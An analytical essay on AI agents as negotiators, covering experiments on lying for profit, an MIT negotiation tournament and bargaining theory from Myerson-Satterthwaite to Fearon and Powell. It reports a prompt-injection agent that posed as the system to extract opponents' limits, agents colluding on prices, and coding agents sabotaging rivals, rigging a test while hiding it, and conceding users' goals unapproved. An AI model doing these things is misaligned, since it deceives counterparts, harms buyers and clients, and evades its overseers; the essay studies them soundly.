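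A second AI judge rated how suitable each agent seemed for repeat business, based on qualities such as integrity, reliability and willingness to give and take. Agents rated higher than their counterparts got smaller shares, by about 1.8 points for a typical difference in ratings. Conduct that encourages repeat business thus seems to reduce an agent's share of the current deal, though part of the reduction may come from generosity rather than honesty, since both raise the rating.

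### Training an agent for profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether profit and dishonesty are correlated. Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself over ten groceries, such as a loaf of bread or a kilogram of rice. Negotiations lasted up to six rounds, and in each round the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and an offer. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two offers. In some negotiations, only one side knew the other's price limit.

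An AI judge that could see both sides' limits scored honesty from 0 to 4. An outright lie earned 0, a misleading but technically true claim 1, and keeping quiet without misleading anyone 2. Agents that volunteered information scored higher. When only one side knew both limits, its average score was between 1.0 and 1.3, depending on the model, so these agents misled the other side as well as withholding information. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose minimum for a loaf was $1.32 claimed that it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold at that price.

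On average, though, the better-informed side did worse, the opposite of what theory predicts. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer didn't know the seller's, the seller got 29 percent of the surplus and the buyer 70 percent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side made ambitious offers and the informed side moved towards them. The informed side's misleading claims did too little to prevent this. The experiment doesn't show what an honest agent would have earned in the same position, so lying might still have helped.

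The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for the share of the surplus it won, with no reward or penalty for honesty. Depending on the training method, a model trained as a seller raised its prices by 35 or 47 percent of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by 0.4 or 0.7 points. A model trained as a buyer lowered its prices by about 45 percent of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points. One trained seller charged so much that the average price was above the buyer's limit, and its untrained buyers lost money.

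Training changed trust less predictably. Trained sellers became warier of what buyers told them, but trained buyers became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. The researchers saw this greater credulity in about ten separate training runs. Training an agent to bargain harder therefore does not necessarily make it more sceptical.

Training one model to play both roles against itself did not teach it to cooperate. Sellers gained at buyers' expense, and fewer deals closed. When only one side knew the other's limit, the buyer and seller together lost up to 14 percent of the surplus.

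The judge may have marked some agents down for greed rather than for false statements. In one sale of salt, the trained seller opened with a bland message about finding a mutually agreeable price but asked for more than the buyer could afford, and the judge gave it 0 for honesty. The researchers note that the language stayed bland while the offers became extreme. Still, Liu and colleagues' trained buyer, described earlier, did make a plainly false claim about its budget. Neither team rewarded lying itself, and a company that trains an agent only on the profit it makes should expect some lying.

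### The MIT competition

A much larger experiment seems at first to suggest the opposite. In February 2025, researchers led by Michelle Vaccaro at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a tournament for AI negotiators, modelled on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's contests around 1980. Axelrod had invited experts to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and programs that began by cooperating did best. The new contest drew entrants from more than 40 countries, whose agents held over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

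Entrants each wrote instructions for an agent, and every agent then negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract and the terms of a job. An early version of the study, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, says that all the agents ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from the instructions. The researchers measured how much value each agent claimed, how much value the two sides created together, what impression the agent left on its counterpart and how quickly it reached a deal.

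One entrant named their agent "The Art of the Deal" and instructed it to win by ruthless tactics, without regard to fairness. Its counterparts routinely walked away, so it closed few deals and claimed little value. Many entrants, including this one, had assumed that being polite to a machine would not help.

Warm agents, whose instructions stressed friendliness and empathy, did better overall. In the early version's analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, they reached agreement more often in all types of negotiation. In those with several issues, they also earned more and created more value with their counterparts. But their advantage came from avoiding breakdowns. In the deals that closed, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. A warm agent therefore suits a client who must have a deal, while a client with good alternatives might accept more failures in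 exchange for better terms. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared more thoroughly than its rivals. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, it wrote an analysis of its role and goals, the importance of each issue and when it should walk away. Negotiation teachers recommend this preparation, but few people would do it 400 times. In this technique, called chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-4o-mini did this only when instructed to, whereas many newer models do it by default, so the same instructions would probably give a smaller advantage today.

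Vaccaro compares the success of warm agents with that of "nice" programs in Axelrod's tournaments. The comparison is suggestive, but a warm agent isn't necessarily honest. Another successful agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport like a therapist and then use whatever it learned to extract as much value as possible. It combined warmth with dominance, did well at both closing deals and claiming value, and left its counterparts with a good impression. A person who confided in such an agent might call that manipulation, even if everything the agent wrote was true.

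Axelrod's programs also met the same opponent many times in succession and could punish a betrayal in the next round. An MIT agent's main way to punish an opponent was to abandon the deal they were negotiating. The contest therefore shows that ruthlessness can lose an agent deals even in single encounters, at least against GPT-4o-mini, but it doesn't show that truthfulness helps an agent.

### Getting past the agent's judgment

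Inject+Voss, one of the contest's best agents at claiming value, used prompt injection, which means planting text in a message so that the AI reading it treats the text as an instruction. MIT Sloan reports that the agent disguised a request as an instruction from the system running the negotiation. Opposing agents responded by revealing private information, including the limits of what they would accept.

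This works when the victim mistakes its opponent's words for an order from someone entitled to give one. Unlike a lie about a rival offer, it doesn't require the victim to believe anything false about the machine or the market. Walsh notes that a human negotiator would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate, while a language model's training to follow instructions makes it vulnerable. If the buyer's agent reveals the limit of 100, the seller can ask for 99, and the agent's skill at choosing offers makes almost no difference.

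The contest is weak evidence of how often this kind of attack would succeed today, because GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in early 2025 and developers have since trained newer models to resist such attacks. In high-stakes bargaining, however, the attacker would be a rival government or firm with the time and money to look for an attack that works, and one success might be enough.

A client can reduce the damage by telling the agent less, since it can't reveal a limit it was never given. The client could store the limit of 100 in a separate program that tells the agent only whether a particular offer is acceptable. An attacker who controlled the agent could still find the limit by having it try 90, 95, 99 and so on. The program would therefore have to restrict how many offers it checks, and a person would have to handle any beyond that. Without the limit, the agent also can't plan its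 concessions as well.

### When agents cooperate too well

Lying and injection are dangerous because agents are rivals. Agents that get along can also cause harm, either to outsiders or to their own clients. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that show both kinds of harm.

In one study, between three and eight agents sold the same goods at the same cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such markets, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price falls to cost. When the agents could communicate privately, they began to collude almost at once. One pointed out in the first round that a price war would destroy everybody's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

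After the private channel was closed, the agents could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because fierce competition would also push them all down to cost. Anthropic interprets the matching as collusion. If that is right, banning private messages between agents would not be enough to prevent it.

Sellers whose agents collude would gain, although they might be breaking competition law without knowing it. Buyers would lose their best protection against a high price, which is the chance to buy elsewhere. If every seller's agent holds out for 95 for a machine, a buyer can't get a lower price by threatening to go to a rival, however well the buyer's own agent negotiates.

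In another experiment, agents came closer to cooperating at their own clients' expense. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were sabotaging them and began locking each other out and killing each other's programs. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, mostly ended the conflict by force or never ended it, but Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs.

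In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version of the software would win. The losers then handed over the project, giving up what their own users had asked for. One agent had looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to get caught.

A truce was clearly better than sabotage, and the three instructions couldn't all be carried out. In many runs the agents asked a person to step in, which is what most clients would want. The runs in which agents settled the matter themselves are worrying. Suppose the agents of two firms disagreed about who should bear the cost of late deliveries, and settled it by a test that neither firm had approved. The result might be reasonable, but one firm would have lost something it never authorised its agent to concede.

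In an ordinary sale, two agents can't easily conspire against both clients at once, because a lower price hurts one client and helps the other. To do so, they would need to serve some aim of their own or of a third party, such as a developer who built a hidden loyalty into a model. Even without such an aim, they could harm both clients by settling too quickly and missing trades that would have benefited both.

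Agents built on the same model may not need to communicate to act together. When Anthropic had 30 agents start work on a game at the same time, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their part of the code. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then all betrayed one another at the same moment, so they all lost. Two firms that use the same model to bargain against each other should consider how predictable each agent is to the other.

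### Would honest agents win in the long run?

Those who expect AI negotiators to be trustworthy can answer that most of this evidence comes from single encounters. In a real market, buyers would avoid agents known to lie, honest agents would win more business, and firms would train their agents to be honest. Reputation might even matter more for AI than for humans, because thousands of copies of one model negotiate at the same time and the public could learn its habits much faster than a human negotiator's.

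For that to happen, counterparts first have to notice lies. Anthropic tested this by having an agent choose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest sources. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent. Newer models are evidently harder to fool when they can compare sources.

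A lie told in a negotiation may never be discovered. A seller who accepts 75 because the buyer's agent said that was its limit will normally never find out that the limit was 100. But if the seller falsely claims that a machine passed its inspection, the buyer finds out when it breaks down. Reputation should therefore discourage lies about goods more than lies about limits. The American lawyers' convention makes roughly the same distinction.

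Counterparts must also act on what they have learned. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate 20 different projects in succession. Any deal needed the approval of four agents, and one of the five secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents scored how much they trusted each of the others, and they remembered only those scores in the next negotiation.

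By the fifth negotiation, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82 percent of their assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. At least 47 percent of negotiations still failed, although each had a possible deal that all four honest agents should have accepted. Some honest agents voted against good proposals because they expected the saboteur to do so and assumed the deal was already lost.

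Sarker and colleagues then added instructions on how to use the scores when making proposals and voting. In the setting where this helped most, agreement among agents running Grok 4.1 Fast was 68.5 percent, compared with 45.5 percent without trust scores. The same instructions with uninformative scores did not reliably help, so knowing whom to trust mattered too. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less, although it was better at identifying the saboteur. These results suggest that reputation can help AI negotiators if somebody designs a system around it. But the saboteur gained by blocking deals rather than by lying to get better ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether honesty benefits a negotiator.

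A bad reputation must also be hard to escape. Anthropic observes that agents now enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. A client whose agent is caught lying can start another under a new name, or keep the name and change the instructions. A reputation would last longer if it were attached to the client, since a firm can't replace itself as easily. A reputation attached only to the model would be less useful, because PieArena found that how much a model lies can depend on the software around it.

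An experiment could decide between the two positions. Researchers would have current models trade with one another hundreds of times under fixed names, sometimes over price alone and sometimes over several issues. They would tell a random half of the agents that they may keep secrets but must never state a falsehood, and the other half that they may bluff. In some markets but not others, they would reveal the facts behind each claim after the deal and let everybody see each agent's record. They would then compare total earnings, counting failed negotiations as zero.

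Reputation would work as its defenders hope if the truthful agents earned more than the bluffers in the markets with public records. A further version could let clients buy a new name for their agent, to find out how high the price must be for honesty to be more profitable than bluffing. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) already uses part of this design, in a game where agents announce their plans, act, and can see a short record of how often their neighbours did what they had announced.

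A favourable result might not carry over to a peace negotiation. A lie about troop positions could be worth more to a government than being believed in every later negotiation, and a rival might discover it only after the troops had moved. The rival could also study the model's record in a million supplier contracts without learning what instructions a general had given it.

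## What better negotiators cannot do about private information

Even if AI negotiators never overspent, never fell for a trick and always chose the best strategy for their clients, some deals that would benefit both sides would still fail. Each side knows only its own limit and can gain by misstating it. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly ordinary conditions, no method of negotiating can fully overcome this problem.

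### The theorem

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows that when one seller and one buyer bargain over an object, no procedure can ensure that it changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then. The result assumes that each side knows its own reservation price, but knows only the range of the other's and how likely each value in that range is. The two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worth making. The result also assumes that neither side takes part if it expects to lose on average, and that no outsider puts in money, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

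The proof covers every procedure, including those nobody has invented yet, by using a shortcut called the revelation principle. If two AI agents haggle for a week, each following the strategy that is best for it given what the other is doing, a mediator could produce the same result by asking each side in confidence for its limit and working out how the haggling would have ended. Lying to the mediator would be like switching to a different strategy in the haggling, which neither side could gain from, so both can safely tell the truth. The same reasoning applies to any procedure in which both sides choose their strategies this way, so each has an equivalent in which a mediator receives honest reports. If no such mediator can reach every good deal, no procedure can, however intelligent the mediator is and however many messages the agents exchange.

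The machine sale shows how a mediator can run short of money. The seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100. The buyer will report its limit honestly only if a lower report wouldn't get it a lower price. The mediator can arrange this by charging the buyer 60, the seller's limit, whether the buyer reports 100 or 70. By the same reasoning, it has to pay the seller 100. Neither side can now gain by lying, but the mediator is 40 short. It could try to recover the money with an entry fee, but a buyer with a very low limit would expect to gain almost nothing from the talks and would refuse to pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that every procedure that completes all the deals that could benefit both sides has a shortfall of this kind.

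### How much the two sides lose

In the standard example, each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. On a scale of 0 to 100, it is easier to compare with the machine sale. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure for this case. Each side writes down a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Both have a reason to shade their prices, and in equilibrium they write

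seller's price = 2/3 × seller's limit + 25

buyer's price = 2/3 × buyer's limit + 8.33

If the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100, the seller writes 65, the buyer writes 75, and they trade at 70. If the buyer's limit were 80, the buyer would write about 62 and the sale would fail, although any price from 60 to 80 would have suited both. They trade only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's.

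To find the cost of these failures, let d be the gap between the two limits on the original scale of 0 to 1. A gap of size d has probability density 1 − d, so

expected gains = ∫ d(1 − d) dd

If every worthwhile deal went through, the two sides together would gain 1/6 on average, which comes from adding up all gaps from 0 to 1. Counting only gaps of 1/4 or more gives 9/64, or 84 percent of that. The roughly 44 percent of worthwhile deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain.

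Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other procedure does better in this case, but a very crude one does nearly as well. If somebody fixes the price at 50 and lets each side accept or refuse it, neither has any reason to lie, and the expected gains are 1/8, or 75 percent of the maximum. The best possible procedure would add only another 9 percentage points. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows more generally that if the seller's median limit is below the buyer's, the two sides can still get at least half of the possible gains despite their private information.

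An AI mediator could reach the 84 percent with honest reports, but only by refusing some deals that would benefit both sides. If the seller truthfully reports 60 and the buyer truthfully reports 80, the mediator has to refuse the sale even though the reports show that both would gain. If the parties expected it to allow such deals, they would misreport their values to get a better price.

A for-profit mediator would turn away even more deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a profit-maximizing mediator in this example arranges a sale only when the gap is at least 50. By the same calculation, these sales produce half of the possible gains, and the mediator keeps half of what they produce.

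The language models in the Yale tournament seem to have done better than this, since o3 closed nearly all of the possible deals. Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as context for the gains that even their strongest models missed. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agents knew past prices, which narrowed the range of likely limits, and some conceded more readily than a perfectly strategic bargainer would. Training could make agents less willing to concede. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained won more of the surplus from GPT-5.4 than an untrained buyer did, but closed fewer deals. If both sides use tougher agents, they may close fewer deals.

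### The same problem between armed rivals

When a sale falls through, the two sides lose only what they would have gained, but failed talks between states can lead to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows that states can end up fighting even when both know war is wasteful, because the side making a demand has to guess how much the other will concede.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. In a war, A would win the whole prize with probability 0.6 and suffer losses worth 0.1, so it expects 0.5 from fighting. B would win with probability 0.4. Its losses would be worth either 0.05 or 0.3, with equal chance, and only B knows which. B therefore expects either 0.35 or 0.1 from fighting, and will accept any settlement that leaves it at least that much. A makes one demand, which B can accept or resist.

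| A's demand | If war would cost B 0.05 | If war would cost B 0.3 | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | B accepts; A gets 0.65 | B accepts; A gets 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | War; A expects 0.5 | B accepts; A gets 0.9 | 0.7 |

A negotiator that calculates perfectly will demand 0.9 and accept a 50 percent risk of war. It will make that demand whenever it thinks the chance that war would be costly for B is above 37.5 percent. A timid negotiator that asked for 0.65 would have avoided war. Fearon shows more generally that, under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war if war isn't too costly for A.

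B can't easily prevent this by telling A what it would fight over. That announcement is cheap talk, because a B that dreaded war would make it too. In Fearon's model, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war doesn't change.

Germany had this difficulty in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would want to sound determined whether or not it was. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor also had something to hide. He didn't want to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Britain may therefore have been late to see that it needed to give a stronger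 warning.

B can make its warning more believable by doing something that a government that feared war would hesitate to do, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking its leaders' reputation on a public promise. But these actions work partly because they make war more likely, so a state may have to risk war to show that it would fight.

### Better intelligence helps, within limits

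An AI might estimate B's costs from B's economy, politics and army. Suppose A's AI is right 80 percent of the time about whether B's costs are high or low. A would then demand 0.9 only when the AI reported high costs, and the risk of war would fall from 50 to 10 percent. If the AI were right only 60 percent of the time, A would do best to demand 0.9 whatever the AI reported, and the risk would stay at 50 percent.

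Better intelligence can also make war more likely. Suppose A believed there was only a 30 percent chance that B's costs of war were high. Without the AI, A would make the safe demand and avoid war. With an AI that was right 80 percent of the time, A would demand 0.9 whenever the AI reported high costs, and the risk of war would rise from zero to 14 percent. B would also have a strong incentive to feed the AI misleading evidence.

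Some wars, though, may come from plain misjudgment. Two governments can have the same facts about weapons and terrain and still disagree about who would win, because war is too complicated for their analysts. Fearon suspects this may matter more than secrets about military strength. He argues that if rivals learned much about each other's strength during a crisis, leaders should sometimes conclude from an opponent's firmness that they were more likely to lose than they had thought. He knows of no clear case of this. If he is right, good AI analysis available to both sides could prevent some wars without either side revealing a secret.

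### Changing the conditions

Since the theorem depends on its conditions, an AI system can do better by changing them.

One way to deal with private information is to let the parties prove facts. If a B with low costs could prove it, A would demand only 0.65. A could then infer from B's silence that its costs were high, and demand 0.9 without risking war. In a sale, a buyer who had been offered another machine for 70 could prove that the offer was real. Proof works for contracts, bank balances and missiles. It works less well for a government's willingness to bear losses, which leaves no reliable record. A client could prove what limit it gave its agent, but it might have chosen that limit to impress the other side.

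Another way is to establish that a deal is worth making. If both sides know that the seller's limit is between 50 and 70 and the buyer's is between 80 and 100, a fixed price of 75 always benefits both, and neither needs to report its limit. AI that estimates limits from past sales could narrow the ranges until they no longer overlap. But agreement isn't certain even then, because each side may prefer to gamble on a better price. In Fearon's example, both states know that a split of 0.6 to 0.4 is better than war for both, whatever B's costs are, but A still does better on average by demanding 0.9.

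An outside sponsor could also cover the mediator's shortfall. In the standard example, with values from 0 to 100, the subsidy has to average nearly 17 per negotiation, which equals the total gains from trade. It increases those gains by less than 3 compared with the best unsubsidised procedure, and the rest of the money goes to the buyer and seller. The two agents could also collude to take the sponsor's money. If the seller reported 0 and the buyer reported 100, the buyer would pay nothing and the seller would collect 100, whatever the machine was worth. A rich country might still think a subsidy worthwhile if it prevented a war.

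*Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites studies showing that the losses also shrink towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because each has less power over the price. Agents that can search with little effort could bring more traders into ordinary markets, but two states disputing a border can't look for someone else to bargain with.

The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to each side whatever happens. Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop this assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and find cases in which two parties can complete every deal that would benefit both. In a later version, they find that enough risk aversion can make this possible. The impossibility therefore depends on the assumption, although a firm that makes thousands of small purchases probably comes close to meeting it.

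### Settling many issues at once

A negotiator bargaining over one issue can always claim it is vital. With two issues, a mediator can ask which matters more, and then the negotiator can't exaggerate the importance of both.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) turns this idea into a general method. Suppose a buyer and a seller negotiate over 100 different machines at once. The buyer's limit for each is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and the seller's is equally likely to be 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. Each side must report each of its five possible limits exactly 20 times. They trade a machine if the buyer's reported limit is higher than the seller's, and the price is the midpoint of the two.

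Without these rules, the buyer would understate its higher limits, for example by reporting 60 for a machine worth 100 to it. Now it can report 60 only 20 times, and it must also report 100 20 times. It does best to save its high reports for the machines it values most, because a low report could mean losing a machine it really wants. Each side may still have to misreport a few limits, since the true values won't fall into five equal groups of 20. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the share of false reports shrinks towards zero as the number of issues grows, and the lost gains shrink with it.

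*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original paper's definition of truthfulness, and the theorem still holds. *A note on linked bargaining* improves the method for sales like these, so that the losses shrink exponentially as the number of issues grows.

This may be one of the best opportunities for AI negotiators. A retailer and a large supplier might trade hundreds of products, and few people would have the patience to rank them all consistently. An agent could do it in minutes if it knew what its client wanted.

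The method fits rival states less well. They usually have few issues to settle, and nobody knows how often a government should report that an issue is vital. The proof also assumes that a side's value for one issue is independent of its value for the next, but a government that would fight for one island would probably fight for the neighbouring one. A government that really cared about every issue would have to report that it didn't, so it would have good reason to refuse to take part.

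### A mediator without an army

In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Hörner, Morelli and Squintani find that a mediator who can only propose terms can sometimes prevent as many wars as an arbitrator who can impose them. The mediator helps by controlling how much each side learns about the other.

In their model, each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war would destroy 20 of it, and each side has a 40 percent chance of being strong. Evenly matched sides expect 40 each from war. When a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side expects 60 and the weak side expects 20. If each side were offered an even split of 50, a strong side would refuse, because it expects 52 on average from war. War would then break out whenever at least one side was strong, which is 64 percent of the time.

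A mediator can do much better by meeting each side privately, asking whether it is strong, and then following these rules.

| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 60–40 in favour of the strong side three times in four, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 with probability 37.5 percent; otherwise quits, and war follows |

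A strong side that receives the 50–50 proposal can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak, and under these rules the two are equally likely. War would bring it 40 against a strong opponent and 60 against a weak one, or 50 on average, so it has no reason to refuse. It would fight if it knew that its opponent was weak.

The mediator quits some of the talks because otherwise a weak side would claim to be strong in the hope of getting 60. The risk of war deters that lie, and war now breaks out only 10 percent of the time. An arbitrator with an army would achieve the same 10 percent rate of war by imposing a split of 57.5 to 42.5 on every unequal pair.

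If the two sides announced their strength directly to each other, the best honest arrangement would leave a 13 percent risk of war. A weak side has more to fear from admitting its weakness when its opponent is certain to hear it, so deterring lies requires a greater risk of war. Hörner and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why mediation is so common. They cite a count in which 30 percent of international crises from 1918 to 2001 had a mediator, as did 46 percent of those from 1990 onwards.

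An AI could be well suited to this job if both sides could check that it kept secrets and followed its rules. A later section discusses whether they could. The hardest rule to follow is the one that sometimes requires the mediator to quit. After hearing from two strong sides, a human mediator would be tempted to try one more proposal, and so would an AI trained to prevent war above all else. But if the parties expect the mediator never to give up, weak sides have less reason to admit weakness. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. Few governments would want to explain to the public that their mediator had ended peace talks because its rules called for quitting at random.

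Confidential mediation also helps with only some kinds of secret. In this model the secret is strength, which affects what both sides would get from a war. In Fearon's example the secret is B's cost of fighting, which affects only B's payoff from war, so the mediator has no information it could withhold to make A more cautious. The mediator could reduce the risk of war only by giving A less. If it halved the risk, for example, it could give A at most 0.675 on average, so A would rather make its own demand and get 0.7.

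### Showing a secret without giving it away

Some secrets lose their value when their owner reveals them. An inventor has to describe an invention to sell it, but an investor who has heard the description may no longer need to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. After he revealed his clock, officials kept changing the conditions for his reward, and he waited decades for it.

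Stephenson and colleagues propose to let AI agents negotiate inside sealed hardware, a part of a chip whose contents outsiders can't read. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, which examines it and makes an offer. If both agents accept, the program releases the invention and the payment together. If either refuses, the program deletes the whole session, including everything the investor's agent learned, which a human expert couldn't forget even after promising to.

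In the model, the two agents split the surplus evenly. If the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it, the price is 70 and each side gains 30. Without the sealed hardware, the inventor would reveal nothing and both sides would lose these gains. The agents don't have to be perfect, because a spending cap limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and a minimum price lets the inventor's agent reject offers that are too low.

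The hardware doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as breaking it is unprofitable. The inventor can divide the secret among chips from several providers, so that stealing it requires several of them to collude. Suppose the theft required three providers, and each had a 50 percent chance of being caught and would lose 10 million if caught. By the paper's formula, the arrangement would protect secrets worth up to 210 million, but a fine would hardly deter a government that wanted its rival's war plans.

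Secure hardware can keep a negotiator's private information secret, but it can't make the negotiator report it truthfully. The investor's agent can examine the invention, but not what the inventor would do if the talks failed. In the model, both sides know by assumption that the invention is worth 40 to the inventor alone. An inventor who could convincingly claim it was worth 70 would raise the price from 70 to 85. Likewise, a buyer whose limit is 100 could enter 75, even if the hardware keeps the seller from seeing the true limit.

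The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how much such a room might help governments. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning, provided it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia would not have believed a boast about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

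A Russian AI running inside sealed hardware could have examined Japan's plans and training records, compared them with Russia's own intelligence, and reported only a fair settlement. That might have dealt with both of Japan's difficulties, if the records were genuine. But even a short report can reveal private information. If the AI recommended large concessions, Russia would learn that Japan was stronger than it looked and could start sending reinforcements. Similarly, Stephenson and colleagues argue that just knowing a controlled chain reaction was possible would have helped the Manhattan Project's rivals.

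The Russian AI could not have found in any archive how many soldiers Japan's leaders were willing to lose over Korea. It would have had to get that information from the Japanese AI, which would have had only what its government chose to share with it.

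## Whether AI can make promises binding

Some wars continue long after each side has learned what the other can do. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) cites figures showing that of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Hidden information may explain why such wars start, but it doesn't explain well why some last a decade. Better information can even make war more likely. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and prepared to fight as it became more certain.

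Powell thinks commitment problems may explain such cases better. The two sides can see a good deal but can't trust each other to keep it.

### A promise that B will want to break

Suppose two states, A and B, have two prizes to divide, one today and one tomorrow, each worth 1. The winner of a war today takes both prizes, while the winner of a war tomorrow takes only tomorrow's. Fighting on either day lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A would win a war today 70 percent of the time, but B is growing fast, so A would win a war tomorrow only 30 percent of the time.

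If they fight today, A expects 70 percent of 2, minus 0.1, which is 1.3, and B expects 0.5. Both would do better if A took all of today's prize and 0.4 of tomorrow's, for a total of 1.4, and B took the remaining 0.6.

But by tomorrow A can expect only 0.2 from a war, so B can offer 0.2 instead of 0.4 and A will accept. A can foresee this today, so it expects 1.2 from peace even if B gives up all of today's prize. It expects 1.3 from war, so it attacks. Neither side has lied or miscalculated. B would gladly promise the 0.4, but A has no reason to believe it.

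Negotiating skill does matter in this example, because I assumed that B dictates tomorrow's terms.̶ 

A would have no reason to attack if it could still get more than 0.3 tomorrow, and B would accept a deal that gave A up to 0.4 rather than fight. A better negotiator for A could therefore prevent this war, and a better one for B could cause it. With a larger shift in power, bargaining skill can't prevent war. If A's chance of winning falls from 80 to 20 percent, war today is worth 1.5 to A, but peace is worth at most 1.3, because tomorrow B would fight rather than accept less than 0.7.

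Under Powell's general rule, the two sides fight if the amount the rising side can secure by force will grow by more than the surplus from peace. When A's chance falls from 80 to 20 percent, the amount B can secure by force rises from 0.3 to 0.7. That gain of 0.4 exceeds the surplus from peace, which is 0.2, so they fight.

The same rule applies to surprise attacks. Suppose war destroys a fifth of a prize worth 1, and whoever strikes first wins 70 percent of the time. Each side expects 0.56 from striking first, and no division can give both of them that much. The rule also applies to bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. The two sides can keep making concessions without a war if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a single concession makes war certain only if it shifts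 the odds of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

B would gain from being able to make a binding promise. If it could commit to handing over 0.35 tomorrow, A would get 1.35 from peace and would not attack, leaving B with 0.65 instead of 0.5.

### An agent with its hands tied

B might try to bind itself by giving an AI control of tomorrow's negotiation, with unchangeable instructions to let A have 0.35. Using an agent this way is an old idea, though negotiators have mostly used it to get more for themselves. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Because announcing a limit of $16,000 proves nothing, the buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party that they will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than that. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than the house is worth to them, so a seller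 who sees the bet has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

A buyer can also make a price limit binding by negotiating through an agent. If a company's board authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the seller gains nothing by arguing for more. A simple program that cannot exceed its limit might therefore get a better price than a brilliant negotiator who is free to raise the offer.

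The seller has to know about the limit, though. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asks whether a contract that the counterpart can't see could bind an agent in this way. He argues that it can't if everyone knows that some contract would make the agent act just as the client wishes, and that the agent and client have the same preferences about income and effort. The counterpart will then expect the agent to do whatever suits the client at the time. Katz adds that these conditions usually fail in practice. A client may have to write a contract that motivates the agent or shares risk with it, and those terms can bind the agent as a side effect.

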